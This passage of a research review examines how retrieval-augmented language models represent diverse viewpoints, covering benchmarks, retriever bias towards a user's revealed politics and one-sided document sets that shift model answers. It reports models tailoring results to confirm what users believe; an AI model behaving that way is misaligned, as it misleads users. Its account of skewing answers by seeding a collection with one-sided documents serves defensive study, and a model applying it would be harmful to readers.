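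Even with perfect grouping, claim diversity doesn't measure diversity of stance. If a model's answers on basic income contain eight equally common claims, all in favour (it reduces poverty, cuts paperwork, helps carers and so on), their claim diversity is 8. A second model that makes two claims for the policy and two against, equally often, scores only 4, even though it presents both sides. Most of the 155 topics weren't policy disputes. Much of what retrieval adds to an answer about the Falklands War will be dates, names and casualty figures, which are useful to a reader but don't make the answer more pluralistic.

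The experiment also lacked a condition, like the one Zhang, Milli and colleagues used, in which the model is told to vary its answers but gets no documents. Part of the gain may therefore have been possible without retrieval. A study that adds this condition should also measure quality, because prompts that ask for variety often make answers worse, as *DIVERGE* notes.

### What one reader sees

Claim diversity is measured across many answers, but a reader usually sees only one. Suppose four claims matter equally on some question. One assistant gives every reader all four, while another gives each reader one chosen at random. Pooled over many readers, both assistants have a claim diversity of 4, but only the first satisfies Overton pluralism.

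Models have moved from something like the second pattern towards the first. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared a version of Meta's Llama 2 before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They asked 434 disputed yes-or-no questions, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4 label every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Before the training, most answers took one side. Afterwards, many more gave both sides, and the five answers to a question agreed with one another much more often. The average answer grew from 37 words to 412, and the overlap in vocabulary between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

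That is a loss of diversity by a pooled measure, but Lake and colleagues argue that little of value disappeared. They looked for information that the untrained model gave and the trained one omitted, and found that answers containing a lot of it tended to be unhelpful. This is compatible with the calculation by Slocum and colleagues, in which training turns raters' modest preferences into a model's near-certainties. If most raters prefer an answer that covers both sides, the same process will make the model produce two-sided answers nearly every time.

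An answer that Lake and colleagues would label "both" is less reassuring when a question has more than two sides, because it might cover only two of them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that yes-or-no questions are unrealistic. In their own benchmark, they found six distinct viewpoints among participants on whether the government should tighten gun control or protect the right to bear arms.

Their measure, the OvertonScore, takes its list of views from people. Each participant wrote a short opinion on three questions, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well each of eight models' answers represented their own view, from 1 to 5. An algorithm then sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns, each of which stands for a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. For a question x,

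coverage = (number of viewpoints covered) / (number of viewpoints found)

and the OvertonScore is the average coverage over all the questions. Suppose an answer on gun control represents the supporters of stricter laws, 61% of participants, and a mixed position held by 5%. It covers two viewpoints out of six and scores 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, which gives this answer 0.66.

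With weights, the eight models averaged 0.48, below the 0.52 that an answer would score by satisfying only the largest group on each question. Only DeepSeek V3 scored above 0.52. The scores are probably low because people who share an opinion still disagree about whether a given paragraph represents it well. Mentioning a view is therefore not enough to make its holders feel represented. Documents written by those holders might supply the missing reasons and wording, but the benchmark has not tested this because it compares models, not retrieval settings.

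If a viewpoint counts as covered when at least one of the eight models covers it, the unweighted score rises from an average of 0.39 to 0.69. A system that combined the eight answers into one could therefore, in principle, recover many of the views that a single answer misses. None of the eight answers covered the remaining 31% of viewpoints to the satisfaction of the people who hold them. Retrieval could show a benefit that pooling models does not by covering some of these.

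Comparing answers with and without retrieval on this measure would be affordable now, because a language model can stand in for the human raters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues showed this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given each participant's written opinion and some of that person's other ratings. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.88 with the human one. Individual scores were less reliable. On the political questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.33 with Gemini as the judge and 0.23 with human raters, so a gain from retrieval of less than 0.1 would be hard to tell from judging error. The judge may also be weakest where retrieval matters most, since Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against people especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. They also recommend reporting how often rare views with real supporters appear, because an average can stay the same while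 those views disappear.

### When documents narrow the answer

Retrieval can take away from an answer as well as add to it. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) skipped the search step and put chosen arguments straight into the prompt. It used about 1,000 human-written arguments on 107 issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments about American controversies. The models had to pick a side, first with no arguments, then with arguments from one side only, with a three-to-one majority, and with equal numbers from each side. The study tested five models on all 107 issues and four more on the ten issues where the first five had disagreed most.

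When given no arguments, the models were often as one-sided as the theory predicts. In 38.6% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of answers took the same side. Documents could help in these cases, since asking again would almost never bring up the other position. On other issues, the model's answers were already varied without documents, and one-sided documents removed that variety. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether historic statues should come down. It supported removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal in 97.2% of answers when given only arguments against it. A reader who asked this model for its position would have had a better chance of seeing either view without retrieval than with a search that returned only one side.

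When sources are split three to one, models' answers don't reflect that split in proportion. Given three arguments for removing statues and one against, Haiku favoured removal 93.3% of the time, but with the numbers reversed it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time. When every argument was against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, all of Llama 3.1 405B's answers were against it too. When one argument was favourable and the rest were critical, only 6.7% were. Retrieving documents in the right proportions is therefore not enough to achieve distributional pluralism. The same result is encouraging for Overton pluralism, because one dissenting document can have a large effect on what the model writes.

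Some answers shifted in the opposite direction to the documents' arguments. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a ban on TikTok after it read arguments against one. Claude Opus 4 had declined to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of trials, but it stopped declining once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. Retrieval may therefore remove a model's reticence about politics, which matters to developers who rely on it.

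Triedman and Shmatikov also combine the shifts into an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100, and all nine models scored between about 5 and 11. The scores can be this low despite the dramatic examples because a change counts only when the majority of answers switches sides. A model that moved from 95% in favour to 55% would get no points for that shift. The models are also several generations old, and a forced choice between two positions shows a model's stance, not the range of views in a normal answer. Still, the experiment shows that the mix of retrieved documents can determine whether retrieval broadens or narrows the answers.

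Web search doesn't supply a balanced mix of political issues by default. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) sorted the US political issues that appeared in search results and chatbot answers into five categories, from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic. Equal treatment would give each category 20%. On Bing, issues with a milder link to the Democrats were 24 percentage points above that share, and those with a strong link were 14.5 points below it. For ChatGPT, the same two categories were 14 points above and 14.8 points below, though these figures rest on only four or five queries. The categories describe which issues come up, not which side a text takes on them. Because the two patterns are similar, a model with a skewed choice of issues may find a similar skew when it searches.

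*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer of the views in a real discussion when the user has revealed a belief. Neutral prompts, like those in *MillStone*, avoid this effect. But real users often reveal their beliefs, and a search query written from their message may retrieve documents with the same slant. A comparison that used only neutral questions could therefore overstate the range of views these users would see, with or without retrieval.

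### AI-written pages in the collection

The Copenhagen team warn that their main result may hold only while people write the pages being retrieved. Retrieval added variety because those pages contained claims that models tend to leave out. As assistants write more of the web, searches will increasingly return text that tends to leave out the same claims.

The earlier example shows roughly how fast diversity is lost. Suppose the human-written pages on basic income make four claims in shares of 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, for a diversity of 3.8, and AI-written pages make the same claims in shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, for a diversity of 2.6. If half the collection is AI-written, the combined shares are 55%, 15%, 15% and 15%, and diversity falls to 3.3. If nine tenths is AI-written, diversity falls to 2.7, and almost none of the advantage remains. All four claims are still in the collection,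 but the rarer ones are harder to find, so a system that reads five passages will miss them more often.

This arithmetic assumes that the system draws on both kinds of page in proportion to their numbers. The company Graphite reports that, in its own simulations of AI search, models favoured their own writing even after it controlled for the quality of the references. Answers collapsed in 1,216 of 1,528 runs (79.6%), and a single reference written by the model itself could trigger a collapse. This rate depends heavily on how the simulation is built, so it doesn't predict how often answers would collapse on the web. The preference for self-written sources is more worrying, because it would let a small amount of AI text do more damage than its share of the collection suggests.

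Research on training suggests two partial remedies. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) trained small models for ten rounds on text the models had produced. A single model trained on all the data began well but deteriorated quickly. Four models, each trained on a separate quarter of the data, had the best average performance over the ten rounds. Mixing 10% of the original human text back in at each round also slowed the decline, but less than using several models did. Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted human-written text, not which opinions they expressed, and did not use retrieval.

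If the lesson carries over, a web written by many dissimilar models would be a better source than one written by a few similar ones. But Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models are alike, and this holds even after the corrections by Schaeffer and colleagues, so it is hard to rely on models being dissimilar. A builder has more control over keeping human writing in the collection. An archive from before 2022 is almost free of AI-written text, but it has no arguments about anything that has happened since. A builder who wants current opinion therefore needs newer sources with known human authors, such as signed articles, interviews and survey responses.

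## Finding documents that hold different views

A collection of recent human writing broadens the range of views in an answer only if the retriever finds passages that disagree with each other. Ordinary retrievers rank passages by how close they are to the question, usually measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Shared topics and vocabulary raise this similarity, even between passages that take opposing views on an issue such as immigration.

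### Why a ranking by similarity does not look for disagreement

As the Claude Shannon example showed, a sentence and its negation can have very similar embeddings. A contradiction can count as a closer match than a harmless rewording. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original sentence. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98.

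Specifying in the query which side to look for does not solve the problem. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, preceded each claim with an instruction to find arguments supporting or attacking it. The best of their three embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, still returned arguments for the wrong side 39.7% of the time. They then deleted words from the query one at a time and measured how its similarity to the arguments changed. The words of the claim accounted for about three quarters of the total change. Deleting the word that named the stance increased the query's similarity to arguments for the wrong side by only 0.036 on average.

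Sparacino and colleagues reduced the share of wrong-side results to 2% by training the model on examples that paired a query with one argument on the requested side and one on the wrong side of the same claim. On a separate set of arguments, however, the share of results that took the requested side but concerned a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, because the trained model gave too little weight to the topic. More varied training examples reduced this side effect in the stronger models.

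Many systems add a reranker, a second model that processes the query together with each candidate passage and reorders the list. A standard reranker barely helped the untrained retriever, reducing wrong-side results from 39.7% to 38.5%. When the researchers applied it to the trained retriever's output, wrong-side results rose from 2% to 35.3%. A developer who trains a retriever to distinguish between stances but keeps the usual reranker could lose nearly all of the benefit.

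Full arguments for opposing views differ more than a sentence differs from its negation. The case for less immigration may be about rents and wages, and the case for more may be about care homes and an ageing workforce. The embeddings of documents making these two cases can then be so far apart that the question's single embedding cannot be close to both. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four retrievers on factual questions with several correct answers, and all four did worse as the documents containing the answers were further apart.

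They also built artificial data in which each query had five widely separated targets. A model that produced one embedding per query found all five at most 21% of the time, while a model that produced several embeddings always found all five. Using several embeddings improved results by only 4% and 21% on two sets of real questions, where the target documents were much more alike. They did not test opinions, but the same geometry applies to any question whose answers are written in different terms. A similarity ranking can therefore rank a view and its denial about equally when their wording is close, and can miss a view when its supporters talk about something else.

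### Absent from the collection, or ranked too low

When an answer leaves out a view, either the collection has no document expressing it, or the retriever ranked every such document below the cut-off. A builder needs to know which happened, because adding documents helps only in the first case and improving the search helps only in the second.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a system that lacked the documents it needed. Its curated collection ended in 2013, and it left 59% of the questions about positions in a live policy debate unanswered. Open web search left only 2% to 10% unanswered across the larger types of question, but between 25% and 58% of its reviewed answers carried a source flagged as a concern, depending on the type of question, against at most 10% for the curated collection. When a question goes unanswered, users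 can at least see that something is missing, which they can't tell from a fluent answer that gives only two of three views.

The main attempt to measure both failures on contested questions is the BERDS benchmark. In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) assembled 3,208 questions from opinion surveys, the debate website Kialo and Arguana, a set of opposed arguments. One question asks whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good. Each question has a list of views, 2.3 on average, so most have one supporting and one opposing view. GPT-4 wrote many of the questions and views, and a manual check of 60 examples found two minor errors.

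They compared three collections, all split into 100-word passages. Wikipedia supplied 22 million passages, and Sphere, a snapshot of the web, supplied 906 million. The third collection came from the top 100 Google results for each question, about 4,500 passages per question. The retrievers ranged from BM25, which matches words rather than embeddings, to NV-Embed-v2, then the leading embedding model on a standard public ranking.

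To decide whether a passage contains a view, a judge model reads the passage and a one-sentence statement of the view. It answers "yes" only if the passage supports the statement, explicitly or implicitly, and "no" if the passage opposes the view or merely mentions its subject. Chen and Choi labelled 542 pairs of passages and views by hand to test the judge, and it agreed with them on 87.6%. This is only slightly more than the 83.2% that a judge would reach by always answering "no", since only 16.8% of the pairs were positive. The reported scores imply that roughly a third of the judge's positive verdicts contradicted the human label. A second human labeller agreed with the first on 85.2% of the pairs that both labelled, which suggests that the task itself is hard.

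A question counts as a success only if the retrieved passages contain every view the benchmark lists for it. On the Sphere collection, the first passage returned by the retriever NV-Embed-v2 contained one of the views for 71% of questions, but its top five passages contained all of them for only 39.5%. No other combination of retriever and collection did better. The abstract of the 2025 conference version gives a best result of 33.74%, which matches the score of an older retriever, Contriever, with extra queries. By either figure, the top five passages miss at least one view for most questions.

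Looking further down the ranking helps separate the two failures. The table gives results for Contriever alone, except in the last column, which pools the top 100 passages from several retrievers.

| Collection | All views in top 5 | In top 10 | In top 100 | In pooled top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 14% | 24% | 56% | 63% |
| Sphere (web snapshot) | 31% | 46% | 83% | 89% |
| Google results | 26% | 41% | 76% | 81% |

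On Sphere, Contriever's top five passages lacked a view for 69% of questions, but the pooled passages lacked one for only 11%, so most of the failures came from poor ranking. On Wikipedia, the pooled passages lacked a view for 37% of questions, so missing views in the source were also a serious problem, as one might expect of an encyclopaedia that aims for neutrality.

The pooled figures probably overstate how many views the collections contain. With hundreds of passages per question, a few wrong judgments are enough to mark a missing view as found. But some views counted as missing may appear below rank 100. The broad contrast between Wikipedia and the web should hold despite both problems, but it is uncertain exactly how many views are absent and how many are just ranked low.

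Newer retrievers have not removed the ranking problem. In *MULTI3IR*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) tested three on questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Many of the "perspectives" in this benchmark are facets of a topic, not opinions. For the question "Why are so few foods blue?", one facet is the rarity of blue pigments and another is how people perceive blue food. In the top 20 results, one facet usually received far more coverage than the others.

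To find the cause, Song and colleagues replaced each question with written descriptions of its perspectives and ran a search for each description. These searches found documents that the original question had missed. The three retrievers covered between 44% and 57% of perspectives in their top ten documents, compared with 29% for the best retriever when it searched with the question alone. The gap was still between 19 and 36 percentage points when the retrievers returned 100 documents. The question's embedding was close to only some of the relevant documents, so for someone building a retrieval system, retrieving more documents is a poor substitute for changing the query.

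### What reranking and extra queries add

Chen and Choi tried two inexpensive remedies. The older one, maximal marginal relevance, rebuilds the top of the list one passage at a time. At each step it picks the passage with the highest value of

λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (greatest similarity to any passage already picked)

A lower λ gives more weight to how much a passage differs from those already on the list. This reranking increased the share of fully covered questions in four of the eight combinations of retriever and collection. In the best case, Contriever on Sphere, the share rose from 30.6% to 33.6%. In all eight, fewer of the returned passages contained any of the listed views.

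The tuned values of λ help explain the small gains. In seven of the eight combinations, the best value was 0.95 or 0.99, so the method worked best when it barely penalised similarity between texts. This penalty may fall more heavily on two opposed passages about gun control than on two passages that take the same side for different reasons.

For query expansion, GPT-4 wrote several perspectives on each question before the search. The retriever then searched for each perspective separately, and the system merged the lists by taking one passage from each in turn. Coverage rose in six of the eight combinations, but never by more than 3.4 percentage points. It fell by 1.6 points for Contriever on the Google results, and by about half for DPR, a retriever trained on Wikipedia that already did badly on Sphere.

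Expansion can only search for views that the language model generates. One question in the benchmark asks whether more choice leads to unhappiness and stress. The first three perspectives from GPT-4 were that people struggle to decide, that too many options overwhelm them, and that they fear regretting their choice. All three support answering yes, so searches based on them would return more varied claims without adding the opposing side.

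Later results are also mixed. Song and colleagues trained a small language model to write five queries for each question. Coverage of perspectives in the top ten documents rose from 22% to 26% for one retriever, hardly changed for another and fell from 29% to 22% for the third. Their own method, SPIN, raised coverage in the top ten to between 34% and 38% for the three retrievers. SPIN leaves the retriever unchanged but adds five learned adjustments halfway through its processing of the question, producing five embeddings that are each used for a separate search. The researchers trained the adjustments so that at least one embedding lay close to the description of each perspective.

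SPIN also improved results on BERDS without further training. One retriever went from 65% to 85%, and the other two, which started higher, gained less than three points. These percentages are much higher than Chen and Choi's because they measure the average share of views found. A search that finds one of two views scores 50% on that measure and zero on the original one. The percentages also depend on matches to documents labelled in advance, so they can't be used to measure how much retrievers have improved since 2024.

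The gains were more even across retrievers on PIR, a benchmark that Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Beyond Relevance* and built from existing datasets. They added a requested perspective to each query to test whether the retrieved documents matched it. Song and colleagues searched with the original questions, without these requests. The top ten documents covered 58% to 60% of the perspectives, and SPIN raised this to about 70% for all three retrievers.

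With fixed query templates, a model doesn't have to guess which views exist. *WARP* (2026), which retrieves sellers' opinions, runs one query about positive experiences, one about the biggest complaints and one about factual information. According to its description, these queries recover documents that "cosine retrieval buries". Positive and negative templates suit product reviews but would work badly for immigration policy, because someone who complains about the present level may want either more immigration or less. A developer who already has a list of views from a survey can write a query for each one in the words its supporters use. The experiment with written descriptions suggests that this could recover more than asking a model to guess the views.

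### How the wording of a question tilts the results

When the retrievers in BERDS found only one side, it was usually the side that supported the proposition in the question. Which side that is depends on how the user phrases the question. Texts critical of ChatGPT support the proposition if the user asks whether it will do more harm than good, but oppose it if the user asks whether it will do more good than harm. Chen and Choi tested the effect of phrasing by searching with each side's statement instead of the question, and the results moved towards that side with every retriever. They call this "retriever sycophancy", though the similarity between a statement and the texts that repeat it is enough to explain the effect.

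Real users seldom type a one-sided statement, but their questions often reveal what they believe. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the retrieval of political news. They used about 17,000 articles from AllSides, a website that groups coverage of the same story by political lean, and chose groups with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles. A retriever that ignored users' politics should then return much the same mix of articles to users on the left and right.

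The researchers took 1,000 stories and had GPT-5-mini identify the angles in each, such as economics or fairness. For each angle, the model wrote one search query as a left-leaning reader might and another as a right-leaning reader might, which produced 3,723 matched pairs. For example, in a pair on the fairness of a higher minimum wage, one query was about whether it is a fair way to reduce inequality and the other was about whether it spreads job losses unfairly. A second set came from Reddit forums where people ask liberals or conservatives questions. Two language models guessed each writer's politics from the body of the post, and the researchers kept the 2,552 questions for which both models chose liberal or both chose conservative.

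The measure is simple. For the top k articles,

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / k

so it runs from −1 to +1. The gap is the average lean of results for right-leaning queries minus the average for left-leaning ones. All six retrievers had a positive gap on both sets of queries, meaning that each returned more articles that shared the asker's lean. The table gives the gaps for the top ten results.

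| Retriever | Matched queries | Matched queries, after vocabulary control | Reddit questions, relevant articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.103 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.195 |

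The gaps for matched queries are small. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in a list of ten changes the lean by 0.2, so a gap of 0.023 equals one such replacement in about every nine pairs of searches, and a gap of 0.045 equals one in every four or five. Gaps this small will rarely remove a side from a list of ten articles, though they matter more in a system that passes on only a few.

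The Reddit gaps look larger mainly because they count only relevant articles, and there were few of those. Only 40% of the top-ten lists contained any, and those lists typically had two. When all ten articles are counted, the gaps for the five embedding retrievers were between 0.020 and 0.056, and BM25 had no clear gap. Liberals and conservatives on Reddit also ask about different subjects, a difference that the matched queries remove. Both sets show an effect in the same direction, and the matched set gives a better estimate of its size. The direction was the same at every depth from 5 to 100 articles.

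### Is it only vocabulary?

Left- and right-leaning writers choose different words, so the retriever might only be matching words, such as "undocumented", that appear in both the query and the document. To test this, Tang, Deas and colleagues scored each word by how strongly it marked one side's queries, added up the scores in each query, and used regression to estimate the gap between queries with equally partisan vocabulary. In the matched set, the gap remained clear for all six retrievers. On Reddit, it became too small to distinguish from zero for BGE-large and Qwen3 but remained for the other three embedding models.

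The BM25 result shows that this control is incomplete. BM25 only matches words, so its entire gap of 0.043 must come from vocabulary, yet 0.038 remained after the control. The control uses a single total for partisan wording, which cannot capture which words in a query match which words in an article. The embedding models' remaining gaps could therefore partly come from vocabulary too.

Another test used simple classifiers to tell left-leaning queries from right-leaning ones by their embeddings in the four openly available models. The classifiers reached an accuracy score (F1) of about 85%. Except in BGE-large, most layers held more information about political lean than the individual words did. The retrievers therefore have access to a signal of political lean beyond vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't proven the retrievers rank articles by this signal, but this matters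 little to a user, since the articles are politically skewed either way.

The wording of a question can also make search results worse. In the same study, all six retrievers ranked the right doctor's reply lower when a health question was in African American Language than when it was in mainstream English. Errors in the artificially rewritten questions may exaggerate the effect, but real questions showed a gap in the same direction, and translating them into mainstream English did not close that gap.

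### Do users get what they asked for?

One reply to the political findings is that a retriever should return documents that match the question. Someone who asks what a higher minimum wage would cost small businesses wants articles about costs, and right-leaning outlets may publish more of those. Some of the matched pairs contain requests of this kind. On the economic angle, the left-leaning query is about how the proposal would help low-paid workers, and the right-leaning one is about job losses. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the retrieved articles are relevant to the query, and a system designed for steerable pluralism should respect such a request.

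Tang, Deas and colleagues accept that tailoring results to a user is not harmful in itself, but they object to results that systematically confirm what the user already believes. This objection applies best to open questions with loaded wording. For example, a person who asks whether the "border crisis" means the country should cut immigration has revealed a belief, but may still want to know whether it is right. Users also cannot see what a differently worded search would have returned, so they cannot agree to how the results were selected.

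For a broad question like this, a developer could run a second search with a neutral rewording and merge the results, while still answering narrow requests as written. The study did not test this remedy on political queries. The remedy would also leave the retriever's other biases in place, including its tendency to rank texts higher when they support the proposition in the question.

### How to check a retriever

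A builder can measure this tilt by running matched queries on the system's own collection. For immigration, the builder might ask in separate queries whether the country should reduce it, keep it at its present level or increase it, and add a query that mentions no option. The builder then labels the stance of the top passages for each query and compares the results. The comparison works even if the collection favours one side, because all the queries are run on the same documents.

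Small tests detect only large problems. With about 2,400 usable pairs, the margin of error on the gap for BGE-large was about 0.011. With 100 pairs of similar queries, it would be about 0.05, which is larger than any gap in the matched set. A small test can still reveal a retriever that reverses its results when the wording changes.

The builder should measure viewpoint coverage at several depths, for example at 5, 10, 20 and 100 passages. If coverage climbs steeply, as it did for Contriever on Sphere, the missing views are further down the ranking, and a later step can select a better set from a longer list. If it stays flat, the builder has to change the queries or add documents. People should check a sample of the judge's verdicts at each depth, particularly on passages that quote a view to rebut it.

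For the remaining check, the builder lists views from a survey or from people who hold them, then reads or keyword-searches the collection for at least one passage expressing each view. If none turns up, the builder needs to look for new sources. Otherwise, the builder runs two searches for the view, one with the ordinary question and one with a sentence that states the view in its supporters' words. If only the second search finds the passage, the question's embedding is probably the problem, and extra queries should help. If neither finds it, the fault lies in how the system splits or embeds the text.

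## Balancing the documents before the model reads them

When the missing views appear further down the ranking, a builder can pick a better set of documents from a longer list before the generator reads them. Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages that several retrievers found in a web snapshot, and the pool contained every listed view for 89% of questions. The builder still needs a rule for choosing, and similarity to the question won't work. Researchers have tried choosing documents that differ in content, labelling opinions in advance, reserving places for each side, and biasing the search against the model's own leanings.

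### Documents that differ from one another

*The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (Carbonell and Goldstein, 1998) introduced maximal marginal relevance (MMR), the reranking rule that brought Chen and Choi only small gains. Carbonell and Goldstein designed it to cut repetition, such as the background paragraphs that news stories copy from one another. A candidate's score is λ times its similarity to the question, minus (1 − λ) times its greatest similarity to any document already picked. With λ = 1 this gives the ordinary ranking, and with λ = 0 it ranks the retrieved documents only by novelty. Carbonell and Goldstein suggested starting near 0.3 to survey a subject and moving to about 0.7 to focus on part of it. In their pilot study, four of five students chose MMR over the ordinary ranking for a search task.

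The rule reduces repetition, but documents on the same topic can express different opinions. Suppose the first document picked argues that immigration should be reduced because it lowers wages. The table shows scores for two candidates for second place, calculated from invented similarities.

| Candidate | Similarity to question | Similarity to first pick | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
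| Against a cut: wages do not fall | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.050 | 0.715 |
| For a cut: housing is short | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.075 | 0.683 |

At λ = 0.5, MMR picks the housing document, so both selected documents take the same side. It passes over the reply about wages because that reply discusses the same subject in the same words as the document it disputes. Agrawal and colleagues make this objection to MMR in general. At λ = 0.95, the similarity penalty is so weak that MMR picks the opposing document, which may partly explain why values that high worked best for Chen and Choi. Grouping documents by similarity and taking one from each group has the same flaw, because two opposed documents can fall into one group.

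The problem with MMR is that it measures how similar texts are. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) keeps the step-by-step rule but instead measures how differently two articles frame an issue. A builder who can measure differences in opinion can therefore still use MMR, though measuring them is the hard part.

### Labelling opinions before anyone searches

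Agrawal and colleagues' system, Opinion-Aware RAG (O-RAG), adds information about each document's opinions and author to the index. A language model reads each document in advance and identifies the subjects on which the writer expresses a view, using a prepared list of 90 to 100. For each subject, the model records whether the sentiment is positive or negative, how strong it is, which emotions appear, and whether the writer relies on personal experience, hearsay or data. It also records details about the author, such as a seller's revenue band and length of time on the platform.

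The system then splits the document into one piece per subject and stores each piece's text with its labels. A post that praises a forum's moderators and complains about fees becomes two entries, one positive and one negative. A question about fees can now match the complaint without the praise weakening the match. The search then works as usual. O-RAG doesn't set how many positive or negative entries reach the generator, so any balance has to come from better matching.

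Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on two collections. One held six months of discussion by about 8,000 people who sell goods online, and the other 6,256 reviews of three hotels in Las Vegas, Bangkok and Honolulu. They asked 48 questions about the first and 57 about the second, and compared the top 20 results with those from the same texts without splitting or labels. The Wasserstein distance between the sentiments in the retrieved documents and those in the whole collection fell by 18% for the forum and by 24%, 40% and 48% for the three hotels.

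These improvements are sizeable, but Agrawal and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which opinion was already mixed, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the gains. Some of the improvement probably also comes from better relevance, since documents about other subjects are a poor sample of opinion whatever their stance. In the forum, the share of retrieved documents that mentioned the subject of the question rose from 25% to 35%.

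Five raters compared 48 pairs of answers about the forum without knowing which system had produced which, and preferred O-RAG's in 38 of them (79.2%). For example, when asked what sellers think of the moderators, the ordinary system's answer stated that its results contained no clear feedback on whether moderators resolved problems. O-RAG's answer described views as "mixed but generally positive" and gave sellers' reasons. With so few pairs, the true preference rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. The raters were colleagues of the researchers, who asked them which answer better reflected "a diverse and holistic range of opinions". An answer can seem to do that and still misrepresent how common each opinion is, and the study didn't check what readers concluded about sellers' opinions.

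O-RAG also drew on a somewhat narrower range of authors. Its top 20 forum documents covered 68% of the revenue bands, down from 78% with the ordinary system, and 76% of the categories for time on the platform, down from 81%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the ordinary system's wider range to documents on other subjects. Among documents that did mention the subject, O-RAG raised coverage of revenue bands from 43% to 47% and of time on the platform from 41% to 53%. But it also retrieved 43% more of these documents, and a larger set tends to cover more categories even if the selection is no fairer. A builder who wants small sellers represented in the answer would need to check for them separately.

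Much of the benefit may come from splitting the documents. The researchers scored each opinion from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive) and measured the spread of scores among the retrieved documents as a standard deviation. The table gives results for two of the language models they used to read the forum.

| Index | Spread, Mistral Large as reader | Spread, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as reader |
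|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 6.53 | 9.12 |
| Split by subject, no opinion labels | 7.37 | 13.10 |
| Split by subject, with opinion labels | 8.11 | 11.56 |

With Mistral, splitting accounts for about half of the total gain. With Claude, splitting alone did better than the full system, although the labels still brought in a wider range of emotions. More spread isn't always better, since a retriever that returned only the angriest and happiest posts would score very well. The comparison doesn't include distances from the collection for the version without labels, so it's unknown which part of the system brought the results closer to the collection's opinions. Splitting is the sensible first step, and it helps with any document that covers several subjects.

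O-RAG's labels describe sentiment towards a subject, which works for subjects such as hotels and fees. Policy questions need labels for stance, because an angry text can support either side.

### A fixed number of places for each side

Stance quotas control the mix of documents directly. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, put a small classifier between the retriever and the generator. The retriever returns 50 documents, and the classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the position in the question. A simple rule then picks five:

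1. Take the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one.
2. If a group has too few, look for more of that kind down to rank 50.
3. If places are still empty, fill them with the highest-ranked documents left, whatever their stance.

The system also adds a warning to the generator's prompt that the documents may be unbalanced, and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

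Yang and colleagues tested the quota on collections they had deliberately made one-sided. They used 210 questions on 42 contested topics, with arguments for and against from ProCon, a website that also supplied the arguments for *MillStone*. They added up to seven model-written documents per topic, all supporting the position in one version of the collection and all opposing it in the other. Two people checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged every one clearly one-sided and supported by its sources. A filter for false claims would therefore not be expected to remove them.

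Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, and another model labelled each one +1 if it supported the position, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The average label was +0.043 with the original collection. The table gives the averages when the added documents made up 18.9% of a topic's debate texts.

| Documents given to the generator | Extra supporting documents | Extra opposing documents |
|---|---|---|
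| Top five by similarity | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Five chosen by MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Quota, with instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

An average of +0.373 means that supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 37 in every 100. That is a large shift, given that the added texts made up less than a fifth of the debate texts. A smaller share of 6.4% also had an effect, with averages of +0.115 and −0.129. The same thing could happen without anyone intending it, for instance if one campaign group publishes far more than its opponents.

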